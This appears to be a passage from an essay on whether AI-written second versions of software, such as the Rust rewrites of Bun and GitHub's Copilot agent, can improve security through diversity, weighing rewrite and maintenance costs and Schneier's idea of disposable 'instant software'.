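The largest cost of separate programs used to be writing them, and AI has reduced it sharply. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude rewrote its roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. That is about 15 cents a line, not counting salaries.

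Both projects replaced a program instead of adding a second one to run beside it. They are good evidence that memory-safe rewrites have become affordable, but weaker evidence about diversity. A port translates existing logic, so it can remove memory errors while keeping design mistakes. Aas expects AI-assisted moves to be easiest for projects with comprehensive tests, but a new version passes those tests by behaving exactly like the old one, even where the old one is wrong. To get a second version with different mistakes, developers would have to start from the specification. Even then, AI agents that separately wrote the same missile-defence program often made the same geometrical error.

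Maintaining a second version is also likely to cost more than writing it. Every new feature has to go into both versions, and every reported flaw needs a check in both. If a second version as large as GitHub's needed three engineers at $200,000 a year each, maintenance would cost $600,000 a year, five times the AI bill for writing it. AI could reduce that figure if it wrote reliable patches, but about half of the AI-written patches in Hoodlet's small test did not work. Tools can be expensive too. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's website wrote that one compiler costs $100,000 per licence, which makes it too expensive to let AI agents compile at will.

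In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), Schneier imagined a more radical kind of diversity, in which people ask AI for a program when they need it and delete it afterwards. An outside attacker would usually have no copy to study, any flaw would be short-lived, and code in general would become much more varied, which he counted as an advantage for defenders. This partly answers his 2010 objection that two systems are little better than one, because AI could supply hundreds.

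Schneier also noted that today's instant software is generally full of vulnerabilities, that much of it will stay in use for years, and that people will upload some of it to shared libraries where attackers can read it. He did not know how much better AI would become at writing secure code. Programs written on demand would also still run on the same few operating systems and come from the same few models. They would therefore vary most in the top layer of the stack, while PHP2Shell was a flaw in a lower layer.

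AI-written second versions therefore make most sense for programs that are small, thoroughly tested and essential in an emergency. A tool that restores backups is one example. It rarely changes, so a second version takes little work to maintain, and an owner can check its output against the original data before an emergency.
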